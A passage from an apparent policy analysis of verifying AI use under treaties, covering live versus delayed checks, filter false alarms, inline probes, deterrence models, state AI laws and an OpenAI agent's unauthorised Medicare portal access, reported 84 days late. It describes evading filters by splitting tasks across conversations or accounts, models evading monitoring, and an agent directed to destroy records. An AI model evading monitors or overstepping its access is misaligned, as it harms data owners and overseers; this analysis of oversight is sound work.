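A company may not know enough about its users to apply such a rule. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

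Companies can do most of this vetting before the user sends a request. The only live step is then checking whether the account is on an approved list, which takes almost no time. But the Verifier also has to know that the people on the list are who they claim to be and do the work they claim to do. For that, it has to examine contracts and identity documents and perhaps visit laboratories, and no live check can replace this work.

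A user can also spread a forbidden task over many requests that each look harmless. Google's probe missed 8.6 per cent of attacks in a single prompt but 26.3 per cent of those that emerged over several turns. Each attack in that test stayed within one conversation. If the user starts a new conversation for each step, a filter that checks one conversation at a time never receives the whole task. Anthropic therefore also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, even though it fully controls its live filters.

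Random sampling of single answers also works badly for such tasks. Suppose someone splits a task into 20 requests and the Verifier opens 0.3 per cent of all records. The Verifier has about a 6 per cent chance of opening at least one of the 20, but a single request will look harmless. The chance of opening two or more is below 0.2 per cent.

The Verifier would do better to pick customers at random and read everything each one sent. With the same amount of reading, it would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing the whole task. The Prover would have to commit to which records belong to which customer. A user could still avoid notice by splitting the task across 20 accounts, and a Prover helping the user could assign the requests to 20 invented customers.

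### False alarms among a billion requests

Forbidden requests are probably very rare, which makes even an accurate filter's flags hard to interpret. Take a service that receives a billion requests a day, of which one in a million is forbidden. Its filter detects 99 per cent of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others:

1,000 forbidden requests × 99% = 990 true flags

999,999,000 permitted requests × 0.1% ≈ 1,000,000 false flags

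Only about one flag in a thousand identifies a real violation. A company can tolerate this, because false flags only give one user in a thousand a refusal or a weaker model's answer. A Verifier that treated each flag as evidence of a violation would make a million false accusations a day.

Better filters raise fewer false flags, but still too many. At the 0.05 per cent flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, a billion requests would produce 500,000 flags. Even if these included all 1,000 forbidden requests, 499 of every 500 flags would be false. True and false flags would be about equal only if the false-alarm rate were around one in a million.

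As with reruns, the tests so far are much too small to show such a rate. One language model that Alfano and colleagues used as a filter flagged none of the 3,217 harmless coding sessions. That result is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.12 per cent, or 1.2 million false flags in a billion requests.

Checking the flagged requests again is more promising. If a second filter were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 980 true flags and 1,000 false ones. In practice, two filters often make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a text filter partly because they found that the judgements of these two overlap less than those of two text filters.

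People could then review what remained. At a minute each, reading a million flagged exchanges would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour days, but reading 1,980 would take four or five. Any of these exchanges might be a customer's private conversation, so the reviewers would have to work somewhere both sides trusted. The user can't wait for their review, so this part of the judgement has to come later.

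A live filter could still help the Verifier choose which records to check. The 3 million random records in the earlier sampling example would contain about three forbidden requests, while the million flagged records would contain 990. If the filter only logged doubtful exchanges and let them through, the Prover could commit to the flags along with the records, and the Verifier could concentrate on the flagged ones. It would still need some random samples from the rest, because a cheating Prover would try to word its requests so that the filter missed them.

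### What only a live check can do

Only a live check can keep a forbidden answer from the user, since a later check finds it after it has been sent. This matters most for AI agents, which take actions as well as write text. Marino and Lane argue that automatic compliance software could correct violations as they occur, often before they cause harm.

In one example from Alfano and colleagues, the user of a simulated system tells an agent to overwrite a company's billing records and calls this routine clean-up. The probe flagged the request, the agent's reasoning and its command to destroy the data. Kimi K3, a Chinese language model that they used as a text filter, flagged none of the three. If the system had been real, a filter that stopped the agent while it was still reasoning could have saved the data.

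*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents open-source software that runs probes in two ways. An inline probe sits in the model's path and can abort a request before the next token. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and adds no delay, but its warning may arrive after the text has gone out. Only an inline probe can guarantee a stop, so a treaty that relied on blocking would have to require inline probes.

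Such a treaty would also have to settle what happens when a probe is too slow or breaks down. Khatri's software can either let the model continue ("fail open") or stop it ("fail closed"). The Verifier would want the model to stop, since a Prover could otherwise get past the filter by overloading it. The Prover would worry that a fault, or a flaw the Verifier had planted, could then shut down its service.

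The model itself may also evade the filter. Researchers have found that models can sometimes recognise and evade monitoring, and Alfano and colleagues have not yet tested their probe against a model that tries to do so.

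## How much harm is done before a late check?

A late check cannot take back an answer the user already has. If an agreement lets the Verifier open records only after some weeks, a violation can also continue for those weeks. Whether this defeats the purpose of a rule depends mainly on how fast the violation does harm and whether anyone can reverse that harm.

### When discovery comes too late

Some rules exist to prevent a rare disaster. If a model gives someone working instructions for a weapon, that person will still have them even if the Verifier later finds the violation and the state that ran the model is punished. Baker and colleagues concede that even small-scale use of a frontier model may be dangerous, and that their methods may not cover such use. They also warn that methods based on random samples and estimates may not reliably distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

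Baker and colleagues suggest that containment might work better for small-scale use. Every copy of a dangerous model's weights would stay encrypted, and only chips with the agreed controls could decrypt it. This would prevent violations instead of exposing them later, but it relies on hardware security that rivals may not trust.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with timing. They estimate a state's "break-out time", roughly how long it would need to make a weapon, and Harack and colleagues note that this estimate affects how often inspections have to take place. For inference, the equivalent condition is

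wait before the check + time to check + time to respond < time from violation to serious harm.

If the wait is 30 days, the reruns take 10, and the two states argue for another 35 about whether a mismatch was a fault, the response comes after 75 days. That is soon enough if the harm would take a year to develop. But an attacker may be able to exploit a new software flaw within hours, in which case even a check the next morning would be too late.

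### Deterrence with a delay

A Prover that expects to be caught may never cheat. Baker and colleagues write that the other state could respond by breaking the rules too, imposing sanctions or export controls, withdrawing security guarantees, or attacking the violator's systems. All of these would hurt both sides, so ideally the threat alone would prevent cheating. A severe penalty in a month is almost as unwelcome as one tomorrow, so the delay matters mostly because the Prover benefits from cheating in the meantime.

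Harack and colleagues compare an agreement to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating. A simple version shows how long a delay the agreement can survive. Let *c* be a state's monthly benefit while both sides comply, *t* its benefit while it cheats undetected, and *d* its benefit after the agreement has collapsed. The state values each month's benefit at a fraction *δ* of the previous month's. If the other side always discovers cheating after *L* months and then stops cooperating for good, complying is the better choice as long as

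*δ*^*L* ≥ (*t* − *c*) / (*t* − *d*).

With *c* = 3, *t* = 5, *d* = 1 and *δ* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, the state complies if discovery takes six months but cheats if it takes seven. If cheating could bring a decisive military lead, so that *t* is 50, the right-hand side rises to 0.96 and the state complies only if discovery takes no more than about 12 days. Discovery after 30 days would be soon enough in the first case but too late in the second.

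States have accepted weaker checks where they saw less to gain from cheating. Harack and colleagues report that negotiators spent decades on verification before states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security.

Many violations also take a long time to produce results. Baker and colleagues note that developing a frontier model tends to take months, so a 30-day wait would usually leave time to stop a forbidden project before it finished. They also expect better chips and algorithms to make violations easier every year, so no agreement could hold back a given capability forever. In their view, verification could instead give defenders time to understand new capabilities and prepare for them. If that is the purpose, a violation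 that the Verifier stops after a month may shorten the defenders' preparation time by only about a month.

More time also makes mistakes less likely. A live filter can only block an answer or let it through. Baker and colleagues suggest that when a later check turns up something suspicious, the Verifier should first ask for clarification, then investigate, and only after that demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause of the chips, or impose a partial penalty.

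Nobody has yet worked out how much delay is tolerable for each rule. Cankaya leaves open how much hidden cheating would matter, in inference or training. Without that figure, negotiators can't calculate how long a violation could safely continue.

### Why the Prover may want to wait

The Prover often prefers a delay because old secrets are less dangerous to expose. A navy that uses a model in March to plan an exercise in May has little to hide about the exercise by June. A company's weights also lose value as competitors catch up. However, a customer's medical history may be just as sensitive ten years later.

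With cryptographic escrow, the Prover commits to its records now and reveals them later, either at an agreed time or when the Verifier challenges a particular one, and it cannot change them in between. Harack and colleagues point out that the parties can change the length of the delay over time. For example, they could start with 180 days and halve the delay after every year without a serious dispute. After three such years it would be about three weeks, and the parties could eventually move to immediate checks. Harack and colleagues argue that without a delay there might be no agreement.

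The parties could also build trust in other ways. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state might exempt a few sensitive sites or jobs at first. The agreement would limit these exemptions, and the other side could infer something from their number about how much military work the state was doing. A neutral third party could do the early inspections, and its reports to the rival state could be held in escrow for shorter and shorter periods.

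The Prover may have committed to false records, and nobody would find out until the escrow period ends. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend opening some of the records early, ideally chosen at random or by the other side. By the earlier sampling formula, opening 300 random records early would probably expose a Prover that had falsified one in a hundred. The Prover could hold back a few of the most sensitive records, as long as the agreement limited how many.

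A long wait also makes it easier for a state to cheat and then withdraw. With a 180-day wait, it could break the rules for almost six months and leave before anyone opened its first false record, compared with less than a month under a 30-day wait. A state that stayed but refused to open its records would be easier to deal with, because the agreement could treat the refusal as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusing to cooperate can already count as a sign of a serious violation.

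### Three violations and a 30-day wait

Suppose the Verifier can open records only after 30 days, and then checks 0.3 per cent of them at random, as in the earlier sampling example. The next table uses invented figures to compare three violations.

| Violation | What happens before the first check | Chance that the check finds it | Does the check still protect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banned model serves 5 million users | 1.5 billion answers | Almost certain | Mostly |
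| A customer exceeds a monthly computing cap by 30 per cent | 3 million extra chip-hours | High, if the count is complete | Usually |
| A user receives one forbidden answer | The user has the answer for 30 days | 0.3 per cent | Hardly |

In the first case, the Prover records the banned model's answers under an approved model's name. Each user receives ten answers a day. On day 31 the Verifier can sample 150,000 records from the first day, and nearly all of them should fail a rerun. If the Prover had planned to run the model for a year, the check would come after it had given about 8 per cent of the answers. A state that understood this would have little reason to start, unless it could keep the whole service out of the records. But if one request in a million is for forbidden help and the banned model never refuses, about 1,500 forbidden answers would reach users before the first check, and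 the Verifier could not take them back.

The computing cap is the easiest of the three to enforce late. Say the cap is 10 million chip-hours in a 30-day month and the customer uses 13 million at a steady rate. The customer passes the cap on day 24, and the Verifier can open that day's records on day 54, when the customer is about to pass the second month's cap. By then the excess is about 3 million chip-hours, or a month's work for some 4,200 chips, and the agreement could deduct it from the customer's later allowances. But a deduction would not undo the harm if the customer had already used the extra computation to find a flaw in a rival's software.

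For a single forbidden answer, the delay in checking matters less than the low chance of finding the answer. A Verifier that sampled immediately would still miss it 99.7 per cent of the time. If the Verifier does find the record, the authorities can look for the user. Building a physical weapon takes materials and equipment as well as instructions, so a warning after 30 days might still come in time, though it probably would not for an attack on software. A rule against such answers therefore has to rely on live blocking, with later checks to test whether the blocking worked.

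### Laws that rely on later reports

Current AI laws also depend heavily on reports and audits after the event. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*).

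New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline from 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers must also normally send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

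In both states, the reporting period starts when the developer knows about the incident, not when it happens, so a developer that notices nothing for two months has missed no deadline. New York's wording makes it harder to ignore signs of an incident, because the 72 hours also begin once the developer has learned enough to support a reasonable belief that one occurred.

The laws also cover only severe incidents. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or an actual catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity,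 which a treaty between states would have to cover.

The fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. They apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the first fine can't exceed 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The threat of bad publicity may deter such companies more, but it is weakened because the reports are confidential. New York exempts the reports from its public records law, and so does California, according to a copy of the statute at Counsel Stack.

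These reports come from the developer, the party a Verifier would least want to rely on. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors may still find a violation many months after it began. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The Commission can act without waiting for a yearly audit, but these powers do not include checking a model's outputs before they reach users.

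The reasons cited here from California and New York lawmakers do not concern the speed of inference, so this record does not prove that lawmakers tried live checking and gave up. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for a new policy framework (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). SB 53 followed, and the legislature's stated aim was to create more transparency (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). An earlier draft of SB 53 included annual outside audits, but only from 2030, because the committee said the young auditing industry needed time to grow. New York's legislators wrote that timely reports would keep the authorities informed of new risks.

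### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching the cost of public healthcare got into non-public parts of an Australian government website. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the access to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to Services Australia, the agency responsible, to 10 September, 84 days later. Prime minister Anthony Albanese said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*, 2026).

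The known harm is small. OpenAI and the government say there is no evidence that the agent reached any patient's records, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). OpenAI says the agent saw only aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026).

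The delay could have mattered much more if the agent had found patient records or left something harmful on the server. For 84 days, OpenAI did not warn the agency to close the gap, save its logs or look for similar access elsewhere, any of which would have been more useful in June than in September.

The American reporting deadlines would probably not have helped. Both sides accept that nobody was hurt and that the damage was far below $1 billion, so the breach would not seem to count as a critical safety incident under New York's law. If so, the law's 72-hour reporting period would never have started.

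A system like Cankaya's might have helped to settle the dispute about the server. The agent's commands had to leave OpenAI's machines over a network, and a tap there would have recorded a hash of them in June. Investigators in September could have opened the matching records and looked for a command to write files. This would work even after a long delay, but investigators would first have to know which records to open. Harack and colleagues also warn that such records alone cannot verify an agent that uses the internet, because it can move data in and out through outside tools.

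Prompt reporting by the operator could shorten the delay where random checks would not. Baker and colleagues argue that a cloud company or its government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its own chips sooner than a foreign Verifier. Failure to report one may suggest that it was involved. A treaty could therefore set a reporting deadline for smaller incidents as well as disasters, and treat a missed deadline as a violation in itself. The government that receives the report also has to act on it. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and text messages that reveal delays in Canberra too. The public learned of the breach about two weeks after Services Australia did.
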